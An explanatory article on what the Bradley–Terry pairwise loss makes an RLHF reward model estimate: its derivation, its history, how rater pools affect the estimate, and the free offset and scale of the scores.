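# What the Bradley–Terry objective makes a reward model estimate

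## Pairwise labels and the model that turns them into scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single number, the score r(x, y). Developers use the score in place of human judgement because people cannot grade every response that a language model produces during training. To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace its final layer, which outputs words, with a small layer that outputs one number.

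The training data for a reward model are preference labels, each of which records only which of two responses to the same prompt a rater chose. Nobody knows in advance what score a response should get, so turning these choices into scores requires an assumption. Most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparison, which statisticians had long used to rate chess players and sports teams.

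### Where a reward model sits in training

Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to favor responses that people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the procedure in three steps. The researchers first fine-tuned a pretrained language model to imitate good responses, using about 13,000 prompts. They then had contractors rank several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the language model produced responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. About 40 contractors supplied the human data for the first two steps. The third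 step used no human labels, so the contractors' preferences between responses affected the language model only through the reward model's scores.

Reward models are trained on comparisons rather than marks out of ten because raters find it hard to give marks consistently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported that raters of text also struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for a number, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as numbers.

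Christiano and colleagues also ran a test without human inconsistency, in which a program supplied either exact reward totals or error-free comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that a network had difficulty predicting them. On Atari games, neither kind of data was consistently better. The general argument for comparisons therefore depends mostly on what raters can do reliably.

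A comparison does leave something out, though. It tells the developer which response the rater chose and not by how much it was better.

### One comparison, from label to loss

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Response A advises blotting the stain, rinsing it in cold water and soaking it in detergent before the wash. Response B gives the same advice after two paragraphs on the chemistry of wine. A rater reads both and picks A. The label is "A over B", and it would be the same if A were slightly or far better, or if both were poor.

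When one rater prefers response A to response B, another might pick B. In the InstructGPT project, the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. We can therefore treat a label as the outcome of a chance event. The preference probability p is the probability that a label collected in the same way favours A. It can indicate how far A is ahead of B, since a response that wins 99 times in 100 is further ahead of its rival than one that wins 6 times in 10.

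Two other ways of writing a probability are useful here. The odds are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. The log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds. They can take any value, positive or negative; they are 0 for an even choice, and they change sign when A and B trade places. A difference between two scores behaves in just the same way. The logistic function converts log-odds z back into a probability:

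σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

| Preference probability of A | Odds | Log-odds | Loss if the rater picks A | Loss if the rater picks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | −2.20 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2.20 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Suppose that a half-trained reward model gives A a score of 2.4 and B a score of 1.3. The Bradley–Terry model treats the gap of 1.1 as log-odds, and σ(1.1) is 0.75, so it predicts that three labels in four would favour A. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's label, so a confident prediction produces a small loss if the label agrees with it and a large one if it does not. Here the rater picked A, and the loss is 0.29. Had the rater picked B, it would have been 1.39, as the last two columns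 of the table show.

The training algorithm then changes the network's weights slightly to lower the loss, which widens the gap between the scores of A and B, and moves on to other pairs. Some of those labels will contradict the current scores, and training on them narrows the gaps. Over many labels, the average loss is lowest when each gap equals the true log-odds of the preference, if any set of scores can achieve that.

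### The formula in two forms

The Bradley–Terry model gives every item i a positive strength s(i), and sets the probability that i beats j to i's share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = s(i) / (s(i) + s(j))

An item three times as strong as its opponent wins three times in four. Since a neural network's output can be negative, developers use the logarithm of the strength as the score, r(i) = log s(i), and the same formula becomes

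P(i beats j) = e^r(i) / (e^r(i) + e^r(j)) = σ(r(i) − r(j))

In the stain example the strengths are e^2.4, about 11.0, and e^1.3, about 3.7, and 11.0 / 14.7 is again 0.75. Replacing i and j with two responses to one prompt gives the pairwise logistic loss for a single label:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen response) − r(x, rejected response) )

Some papers and code libraries write it as log(1 + e^(−gap)), which is the same quantity.

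The formula is a substantive assumption about choices. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 9 to 1, because the gaps in score add and so the odds multiply. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in their statistical survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note that n items have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, and that the model generates all of them from n − 1 free numbers. For ten items, that is 45 probabilities from 9 numbers. Like many others, they call the logarithm of an item's strength its "utility", which suggests an interpretation that the formula does not supply.

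### From chess tournaments to language models

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published his "law of comparative judgment". He supposed that an object produces a slightly different impression each time a person perceives it, and that someone comparing two objects picks whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. From how often one object wins, a researcher can work out how far apart the two lie on a psychological scale. Thurstone applied the idea to weights and handwriting specimens, and later to statements about capital punishment. His scale for weights measured how heavy the objects felt, which need not match their actual weight.

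The mathematician Ernst Zermelo studied how to rank chess players who had not all met each other equally often, in a paper that scholars date to 1928 or 1929. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, recounts that Zermelo wrote down the strength formula without arguing for it, then looked for the strengths that made the observed results most probable. Minimising the pairwise logistic loss follows the same principle. Zermelo's worked example was the New York tournament of 1924.

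Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula in 1952, apparently unaware of Zermelo's work. According to the passage reproduced in *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*, they recommended comparing items by the logarithms of their strengths, because the logarithms lie on a linear scale. Their model uses the logistic curve where Thurstone's uses the normal distribution, but Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the two usually give very similar fits in practice. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the formula from the axiom that the odds of a person picking one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. When the axiom holds, each option has a strength, and people choose in proportion to it. The Elo system for rating chess players, which American chess adopted in the early 1960s, has the same basis.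 On its scale 400 points correspond to tenfold odds, so the gap of 1.1 between the two stain answers would be about 190 Elo points.

Christiano and colleagues brought the loss into deep reinforcement learning. Their raters compared pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. A network predicted a reward for every step, and the sum of those rewards was the clip's score. The researchers trained the network so that the scores fit the raters' choices. They cited Bradley and Terry and drew an analogy with Elo ratings.

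Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models, but their raters picked the best of four texts, and the loss was Luce's rule for four options. The two-way version followed in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which raters chose between summaries of Reddit posts. The paper describes the reward model as predicting the log-odds that a summary is the better one, "as judged by our labelers". In the InstructGPT project, labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and the researchers broke each ranking into all its pairs, from 6 to 36 per prompt.

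The Bradley–Terry loss is still the default. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook, calls the Bradley–Terry reward model the most common kind and says it accounts for most preference tuning of AI systems. Another textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), teaches reward modelling with the same loss. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), which looks for an alternative, also describes the model as widely used. These are informed judgements rather than counts, because the large laboratories publish little about their training data and methods.

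The setting has changed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026, September version) treats RLHF as one stage among several, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The rater may also be another language model. Lambert reports that AI-generated preference labels perform about as well as human ones in academic work, but that leading laboratories still regard their human labels as a competitive advantage.

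### Many matches or one

Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote for the better of two language models' answers. Like a chess league, it has few players and many games. The site began with Elo ratings and later replaced them with Bradley–Terry scores (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper by the site's operators, reports 50 models and 243,329 conversations as of January 2024. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives a larger count of 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches per model.

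*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) checked the scores against 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as their scores implied. Correcting for such effects barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the scores ranked the models well even though some of the odds they implied were wrong.

In reward modelling the items are responses, and almost every response appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues point out that N responses then yield only N/2 comparisons, whereas estimating N separate scores takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. For 100,000 responses, that is 50,000 comparisons when about a million would be needed. The separate scores would also not be finite, because raising the score of a response that won its only comparison always improves the fit. Rankings like InstructGPT's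 compare each response with three to eight others, but all the comparisons in a ranking come from one labeler in one sitting. The InstructGPT researchers found these comparisons so strongly correlated that treating them as independent data points made the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data.

Reward modelling works in spite of this because the network computes every score from the text with the same weights, rather than keeping a separate score for each response. A label on two answers about wine stains therefore also shifts the scores of similar answers. Statisticians had done something similar since the 1970s, predicting a team's strength from its characteristics before it had played. The shared function also allows a reward model to score responses that no rater has seen, which make up almost all the responses in reinforcement learning.

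It also means that a response's score depends mostly on labels that raters gave to other responses. A chess rating, by contrast, summarises games the player played. The stain advice's score of 2.4 comes from one choice by one rater and whatever the network carried over from other prompts, other texts and other people's choices, so it is unclear what the score measures.

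## Why the loss recovers the log-odds of a preference

For one pair of responses with plenty of labels, the loss is lowest when the score gap equals the log-odds of the preference. This follows from a few lines of calculus and requires no assumption about why raters choose as they do. To interpret the gap as a difference in utility, the value a rater attaches to each response, we need a further assumption about raters' errors.

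### The minimum for a single pair

Take the two answers about the wine stain again, and write d for the score gap r(x, A) − r(x, B). A label for A costs −log σ(d), and a label for B costs −log(1 − σ(d)). If a fraction p of labels favour A, the expected loss per label is

L(d) = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

The logistic function has slope σ(d)(1 − σ(d)). The labels for A therefore contribute −p(1 − σ(d)) to the slope of L, and the labels for B contribute (1 − p)σ(d). Together they give

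L′(d) = σ(d) − p

The slope is negative when the predicted probability σ(d) is below p and positive when it is above p. The loss therefore has a single minimum, where σ(d) = p, or equivalently d = log(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose p is 0.6 and the gap starts at 0. The slope is −0.1, so training widens the gap. If the gap overshoots to 1.1, where σ(d) is 0.75, the slope is +0.15 and training narrows it. The gap settles at 0.41. The table gives the expected loss for three preference probabilities at four gaps.

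| Preference probability of A | Gap 0 | Gap 0.41 | Gap 2.20 | Gap 4.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.693 | **0.673** | 0.984 | 1.848 |
| 0.90 | 0.693 | 0.551 | **0.325** | 0.470 |
| 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.515 | 0.127 | **0.056** |

In each row, the loss is lowest (in bold) where the gap equals the log-odds. This minimum is never zero, because labels vary and no score can predict every one. At p = 0.6, a perfect reward model has only a slightly lower loss than one that gives both responses the same score, so a high loss may mean only that the raters' choices were close to even.

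The loss needs its logarithm to recover the log-odds. Lambert points out that maximising the average log-probability of the labels differs from maximising their average probability. With p = 0.6, a gap of 0.41 gives the observed labels an average probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. An infinite gap would raise that to 0.6, so a developer who maximised the plain average would push every gap towards infinity, however slight the preference. The logarithm prevents this because the penalty for a wrong prediction grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in it.

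### From one pair to a whole data set

A reward model has to fit every pair with one set of weights, and its score gaps can miss the log-odds for several reasons. With too few labels, the observed share of choices for A may be far from p. The network may be unable to produce the right gaps, or training may stop before it finds the best weights. The log-odds of raters' choices may also be inconsistent across responses. The score gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, but the log-odds may not add up this way.

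In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) call the single-pair result standard. They use it to show that the true score function minimises a whole model's expected loss if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and the network can represent that function.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the labels instead of a true score function. It shows that the expected loss is a constant plus a weighted average, over all compared pairs, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual and predicted preference probabilities. This divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and it is zero only when the two agree. In the table, a pair with p = 0.9 and a gap of 0.41 has a loss of 0.551, of which 0.325 is unavoidable and 0.226 is divergence that training can remove.

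The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the guarantee covers only the kinds of comparison found there. It also applies only at the minimum. Mohri and Zhong prove that a loss close to the minimum does not ensure that responses are even ranked in the right order. They imagine two responses so alike that every network under consideration gives them nearly equal scores. A network that scores them exactly equal then comes very close to the lowest possible loss, yet its scores do not indicate which one raters prefer. This is a worst case, and confusing two near-identical responses may do little harm.

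### Whose probability it is

The derivation works whatever makes the labels vary, so p could describe several different things.

It could describe one rater who judges the same pair repeatedly. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* begins with this case, in which a single observer compares each pair often enough to yield a proportion. Raters of text sometimes change their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to judge the same pairs of responses, and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If all the pairs were equally hard and the two sessions independent, this would correspond to a rater who picks the favoured response 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With so few comparisons, the true agreement rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

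Or p could be the probability that a rater picked at random from the pool favours A. Thurstone extended his law to groups in which each person judges a pair once. He thought this was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about the specimens.

Training labels need not match either description. They come from a collection process with its own instructions, filters and mix of raters, some of whom may supply far more labels than others. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for instance, discarded 151 of its 972 main judgements, for reasons including failed attention checks. The p in the expected loss is the probability that the next label from the same process favours A, because L(d) depends on the raters only through the share of labels for A. In each of the pools below, that share is 75%.

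| Pool of raters | One rater judges the pair again | A rater picked at random | The next label | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater picks A three times in four | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Three quarters of raters always pick A, the rest always pick B | 1 or 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| One rater, who always picks A, supplies half the labels; 40 others, who choose at random, supply the rest | 1 or 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.10 |

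A reward model trained on any of these pools would learn the same gap. In the pool with one prolific rater, a developer who took that gap as the log-odds for a randomly chosen rater would be badly wrong, since the correct value is only 0.05. Collecting the same number of labels from each rater would fix this, but it would not show whether individual raters waver or firmly disagree with one another.

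The labels need not come from anyone's judgement. Pukdee and colleagues describe data in which the developer takes the "chosen" response from a good generator and the "rejected" one from a bad generator, independently of each other. The Bradley–Terry model then holds exactly. Up to an additive constant, a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good generator to its probability under the bad one. If the good generator writes A three times as often as the bad one, and both write B equally often, the scores of A and B again differ by log 3, or 1.10.

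### Where the logistic curve comes from

Economists and psychologists infer values from choices using random utility models, which share Thurstone's idea that impressions vary. In the simplest version, the impression a response makes is its fixed utility plus a random error.

The Bradley–Terry formula follows if the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) includes a proof. A Gumbel error of scale 1 falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)). Write Δ for the utility of A minus the utility of B. If the error on A is t, then A wins whenever the error on B is below t + Δ, which has probability exp(−e^(−t−Δ)). Averaging over all values of t, with w standing for e^(−t), gives

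P(A beats B) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−w) · e^(−w·e^(−Δ)) dw = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = σ(Δ)

The score gap that minimizes the expected loss is the log-odds of this probability. Under these assumptions, the log-odds equal Δ, the difference in utility. If the errors have a different scale, the gap is Δ divided by that scale.

Sun and colleagues derive the same formula for raters whose choices are deterministic. Each rater has a fixed bias for or against each response, adds it to the response's true utility, and picks the response with the higher total. The only randomness is in which rater the developer asks. Suppose that, across raters, the bias towards B minus the bias towards A follows a standard logistic distribution. A rater picks A when this difference is smaller than Δ, and the share of such raters is σ(Δ), because σ is the cumulative distribution function of that distribution.

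Sun and colleagues note that the bias differences among three responses are all logistic if the biases are independent Gumbel variables with the same scale. The difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. This sum can be logistic, even though the sum of two independent logistic variables is not, because both differences contain the bias towards B and so are not independent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) also takes the population view, and obtains the Bradley–Terry formula for an agent picked at random from a population with Gumbel noise.

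A preference probability of 0.75 means different things in the two derivations. If the errors occur within each rater, each rater is somewhat unsure about the pair. If the biases are fixed, three quarters of raters are sure they prefer A and would choose it again. The participants who changed their minds after three days show that at least part of the variation lies within raters.

Other error distributions give other curves. Gaussian errors give Thurstone's model, whose curve is close to the logistic one for mild preferences but diverges from it for strong ones. If one unit of utility is the difference that produces a preference probability of 0.6, a probability of 0.9 requires 5.4 units under the logistic curve and 5.1 under the Gaussian. A probability of 0.99 requires 11.3 and 9.2 units, and 0.999 requires 17.0 and 12.2. Because strong preferences are rare in most data and hard to measure,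 labels give little help in choosing between the curves.

Thurstone defined the psychological scale for a single observer as the spacing that makes repeated impressions normally distributed, so he was not presenting the normal curve as a fact about people. He thought experiments could test the definition, because scale values calculated from different stimuli should agree for only one form of distribution.

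If the errors are Gaussian, the best gap for a single pair is still the log-odds, but the log-odds are no longer proportional to the difference in utility and no longer add up exactly across three responses. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) warns that assuming the wrong curve can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the language model trained on them, and he develops methods that do not assume a particular curve. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the reward model outputs a distribution of quality for each response. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which that distribution is a Gumbel curve of fixed shape.

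It is less clear how much the wrong assumption matters in practice. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) reports synthetic experiments in which learning failed when the assumed model of the annotators was wrong. But the paper also notes that pairwise feedback steers real language models reasonably well, and suggests that steering them in the right direction does not require fully recovering the preferences.

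### One label per pair

This argument assumes that p can be estimated from the data, but most pairs in a preference data set have only one label. The network scores all pairs with the same weights, so its estimate for each pair also depends on the labels of similar pairs.

Suppose the data contain 1,000 pairs, each comparing short cleaning instructions for a different stain with a version that adds a chemistry lesson. Each pair has one label, and raters choose the short version in 750 of them. If the network represents these pairs similarly, it must give them all roughly the same reward gap, and the total loss is lowest when that gap is log(750/250) = log 3, or about 1.10. The probability the model learns for one pair is therefore the frequency with which raters chose the short version across the pairs that the network represents similarly.

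Pooling can also hide differences between pairs. If the true probability were 0.9 for half of the pairs and 0.6 for the other half, a network that could not distinguish the halves would still give every pair a gap of 1.10. The correct gaps are 2.20 and 0.41. A network flexible enough to distinguish every pair could overfit by fitting each label individually.

Sun and colleagues prove that pooling works in the limit. In their theorem, a fixed embedding turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, and a multilayer network turns the list into a score. The theorem assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding, and that few of the compared pairs have preference probabilities close to 0 or 1. It also assumes that the network grows at a suitable rate with the number of labels, that the size and number of its nonzero weights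 are limited, and that training comes close to the lowest achievable loss. Under these conditions, the predicted probabilities converge on the true ones as labels accumulate. Over most of the embedding space, the score gaps also converge on the true differences in reward, although the scores themselves are determined only up to an additive constant.

The theorem explains how single labels can be enough, but it doesn't help much in deciding how many to collect. Its error bound shrinks very slowly as labels are added when the embedding has many dimensions. With 100 dimensions, a reward function with two well-behaved derivatives, and the most favourable assumption about extreme pairs, halving the main factor in the bound takes about 67 million times as many labels. The embeddings of large language models have thousands of dimensions. Real networks may do far better than this upper bound, and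 developers usually also retrain the language model, which the theorem does not cover.

Pukdee and colleagues measured the convergence in a small simulation with 16 items and labels generated from a known score function. After training on 128 labels, the network's predicted probabilities were wrong by 6.9 percentage points on average. After 131,072 labels, the average error was 2.8 points, so a thousandfold increase in data reduced the error by about 60%.

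Sun and colleagues also advise comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. When the rewards are far apart, the preference probability is near 0 or 1, where a small error in the probability becomes a large error in the log-odds. If the true probability is 0.6, a prediction of 0.595 or 0.605 puts the reward gap off by only 0.02. If it is 0.99, the correct gap is 4.60, but a prediction of 0.985 gives 4.18 and a prediction of 0.995 gives 5.29. Training corrects such errors only weakly. Widening the gap by 1 beyond its best value raises the expected loss by 0.11 when the true probability is 0.6, but by only 0.004 when it is 0.99.

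A wide gap between the scores of two responses helps a developer who needs only their order. Pukdee and colleagues show that such pairs are easier to rank correctly, because a moderate error in the gap cannot reverse the order. A reward model can therefore correctly predict which of two very unequal responses raters prefer, even if its score gap is a poor estimate of how strongly they prefer it.

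## What the labels fix and what they leave free

The pairwise logistic loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt therefore does not affect how well they fit the labels. Multiplying the scores by a constant changes the predicted probabilities, and so affects the fit.

### A separate zero for every prompt

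Let b(x) be any function of the prompt, with one value for the wine-stain question and another for a request for a poem. Add it to every score, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x). The gap between two responses to the same prompt is then

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + b(x) − r(x, B) − b(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Every label compares two responses to the same prompt, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to that prompt doesn't change the difference between any two of them. The predicted probabilities and the loss therefore stay the same. Zhao (2026) proves this result in *From Approximation to Emergence* and concludes that the zero level of the reward is arbitrary for each prompt.

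Lambert gives the more familiar version, in which adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the preference probabilities. That leaves one constant free, whereas the result above leaves one free for each prompt, or 30,000 for a data set with 30,000 prompts. A chess league has only one free constant because a chain of games connects all its players. One constraint is enough to fix it, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores sum to zero. In preference data, no comparisons connect responses to different prompts, so each prompt has its own free constant. A prompt can have more than one if its comparisons don't connect all its responses. For example, if raters compare only A with B and C with D, each pair has its own free constant.

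Suppose a reward model gives two answers to the stain question scores of 3 and 1, and gives two poems scores of −4 and −6. The gap is 2 in both cases, so the model predicts that 88% of labels will favour the first response. Adding 7 to both poems' scores would make them equal to the stain answers' scores, and adding 20 would make them much higher, but neither change would affect how well the model fits the labels. We therefore can't conclude from the scores that the stain answers are better than the poems, because labels that only compare responses to the same prompt contain no information about which prompt received the better answers.

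A trained network still outputs a definite number for each response, so its shared weights, their starting values and any regularisation determine b(x) where the labels do not. For example, a network may learn from many same-prompt pairs that raters like specific advice, and then score a specific answer to one prompt above a vague answer to another. This extrapolation may be sensible, but it can't be checked against the labels in the data.

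### Conventions for the zero

The simplest convention is to subtract an average. The documentation for TRL, a Hugging Face library for training language models, describes subtracting a reward model's average score from every output. The InstructGPT researchers shifted the scores so that responses written by their labelers averaged zero. Both methods shift all scores by the same constant, whatever the prompt. This makes the numbers easier to work with, but the position of the stain answers relative to the poems remains arbitrary.

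A developer could instead choose a reference answer for each prompt and subtract its score from the score of every response to that prompt. Each difference would estimate the log-odds that a rater prefers the response to the reference, so zero would mean even odds. The new scores would still depend on the choice of reference. A score of 1 would indicate a better response if the reference were an expert's answer than if it were a careless one.

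The choice of zero matters when developers combine several reward models into an ensemble. One cautious method is to give each response the lowest score it gets from any model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that minimums and medians are meaningless if the models have different zeros. In the table, two models disagree about A and B, and adding 10 to both of the second model's scores reverses the ensemble's choice.

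| | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 | 1 | A |
| Model 2 | −6 | −5 | B |
| Lower of the two | −6 | −5 | B |
| Model 2 with 10 added | 4 | 5 | B |
| Lower of the two after the change | 3 | 1 | A |

The mean does not have this problem, since it favours A by 0.5 both before and after the change.

To give the models a common zero, Eisenstein and colleagues add a penalty to the loss for each pair:

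η · ( r(x, chosen response) + r(x, rejected response) )²

Here η is a small positive number. With η = 0.01, the penalty is 0.16 for scores of 3 and 1, and 1.00 for scores of −4 and −6. Shifting either pair to 1 and −1 removes the penalty without changing the gap. If each prompt has one pair and the network is flexible enough, the penalty therefore sets the zero point of the scores without changing the predicted probabilities. When a prompt has three or more responses and raters compare every pair, every pair of scores can sum to zero only if all the scores are zero. The penalty then pulls the scores slightly closer together, which is a reason to keep η small. The TRL documentation recommends 0.01, although the library leaves the penalty off by default.

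The penalty puts zero halfway between the two responses that a rater happened to compare. A pair of excellent poems and a pair of terrible ones can each score 1 and −1, so centring doesn't make scores more comparable across prompts.

To find out whether a response is any good, the developer needs another kind of label. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) lets labelers reject all the responses on offer, and gives this "outside option" a score of 0. Suppose the errors in judging each option are independent Gumbel variables, as in the derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula. A labeler who may choose A, B or neither then rejects both with probability

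1 / (1 + e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The probability that a labeler rejects both responses is about 4% for scores of 3 and 1, and about 98% for scores of −4 and −6. Labelers who pick a response choose the higher-scoring one 88% of the time in both cases, so the rejections supply information that the preferences lack. A positive score now means that labelers are more likely to accept the response than reject it when it is the only one offered. The standard for acceptance still varies between prompts, because the method allows labelers to tolerate more faults in some contexts than in others.

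Labels on single responses, such as whether a summary is factually correct, also fix the reward's zero point. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on such labels can be combined without adjustment.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Raters can link two prompts more directly by judging whether one response answers its prompt better than another response answers a different prompt. If the stain answer A beats a poem C in three out of four such comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model puts A's score 1.10 above C's. This fixes the difference between the two prompts' constants. If comparisons connect every prompt to every other, directly or through a chain, the only thing left free is a single constant added to every score in the data set.

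Sun and colleagues argue that the theory does not require both responses to come from the same prompt. They also expect comparisons across prompts to produce more accurate labels. A language model's responses to the same prompt tend to be similar in utility, but some prompts get better answers than others, so responses to different prompts usually differ more in utility. A rater is less likely to get the order wrong when the difference is large.

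To see how large the effect could be, suppose a rater orders two responses correctly with probability σ(|Δ|), where Δ is the difference in their utilities. If utilities within each prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, about 72.5% of same-prompt labels are correct. If the prompts' average utilities are also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, about 77.8% of labels on randomly chosen pairs from different prompts are correct. Sun and colleagues prove that cross-prompt labels are more accurate on average for a broad class of distributions with a single symmetric peak.

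The proof assumes that a given difference in utility is as easy to judge across prompts as within one, which is doubtful. Two answers about wine stains share a subject and a purpose, so a rater can compare them point by point. To compare a stain answer with a poem, the rater has to judge how well each does its own job and then weigh those judgments against each other, and raters may disagree about what counts as doing well. Cross-prompt comparisons provide information that same-prompt labels cannot, but they may be noisier than the proof assumes.

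### The unit of the score

Multiplying the scores by a constant does change the loss. If 75% of labels favour A, the best gap is 1.10 and the expected loss is 0.562. Doubling both scores widens the gap to 2.20, which predicts 90% and raises the loss to 0.655. Halving them narrows the gap to 0.55, which predicts 63% and raises the loss to 0.593. The labels therefore fix the size of the gap as well as its sign, at least when there are enough of them to estimate the probability. (A network that ranks every training pair correctly can always lower its training loss by stretching the scores, so they may keep growing during training.)

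The labels do not fix the scale of the utilities behind the scores. With Gumbel errors, as before, the score gap is Δ / s, where s is the noise scale, the typical size of a rater's random error.

| Utility gap Δ | Noise scale s | Score gap | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |

In the first two rows, the responses differ equally in utility, but the score gap shrinks to a quarter when the raters are four times as erratic. The first and third rows produce identical labels, so no amount of data could distinguish them. Sun and colleagues remark that the noise constant can be absorbed into the utility values. This is harmless when fitting a model, but it means the score is measured in units of the raters' inconsistency. If a developer hired more careful raters, the gaps would widen even if the responses stayed the same.

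A large gap can therefore reflect a large difference in utility or a small one that raters judge very reliably. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two pairs of responses. In the first pair, the responses are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake in one. In the second pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Raters would choose the better response almost every time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model would assign them equally large gaps, although the difference in the second pair matters far more.

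The consistency of raters' choices indicates the size of a difference only if the noise scale is the same for every pair. A typo, for example, is easy to spot, so raters may consistently prefer the response without one even if it is only slightly better.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Measurement scales differ in which comparisons between their numbers are meaningful. An ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, gives only an order, so any transformation that preserves the order preserves all its information. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, differences are also meaningful. A rise from 10° to 20° is twice as large as a rise from 10° to 15°, but 20° is not twice as hot as 10°, because the zero is a convention. A ratio scale, such as mass in kilograms, has a true zero, so one object can be twice as heavy as another.

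If the Bradley–Terry model holds with a single noise scale, the scores for one prompt measure utility on an interval scale. A gap of 2 represents twice the utility difference of a gap of 1, but a response that scores 4 is not twice as good as one that scores 2. The unit is the noise scale, whose size in utility is unknown. The gap is also the log-odds that the higher-scoring response is preferred, which has no free unit, so a gap of 1.10 means odds of 3 to 1 whatever the utilities are.

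The scores cannot rank responses to different prompts, because the labels leave the prompt's offset b(x) free, and changing it can put either prompt's responses higher. Score differences between responses to the same prompt can still be compared across two prompts if the noise scale is the same for both. If raters' errors follow a distribution other than the one Bradley–Terry assumes, the scores may give only the order of the responses' utilities, even within one prompt.

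Picking the best of several responses to one prompt requires only the order of their scores. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model needs to recover the true reward only up to an increasing transformation. Reinforcement learning also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, because it maximises an average score. If one language model always produces a response that scores 1, and another produces responses that score 3 or −2 with equal probability, the first has the higher average, 1 against 0.5. Replacing each score r with the Bradley–Terry strength e^r keeps the responses in the same order but changes the averages to 2.7 and 10.1, so the second model now has the higher average.

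### Rewards that rank policies identically

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. For a language model, it is the probability π(y | x) of producing response y to prompt x. Whitfill and Slocum prove exactly when two reward functions put all policies in the same order by expected reward. They do so if and only if one can be written in terms of the other as

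r′(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0 and the same for every prompt

One direction takes a line of algebra. The probabilities of the responses to each prompt add up to 1, so summing over prompts and responses gives

Σ π(y | x) r′(x, y) = a · Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) + Σ b(x)

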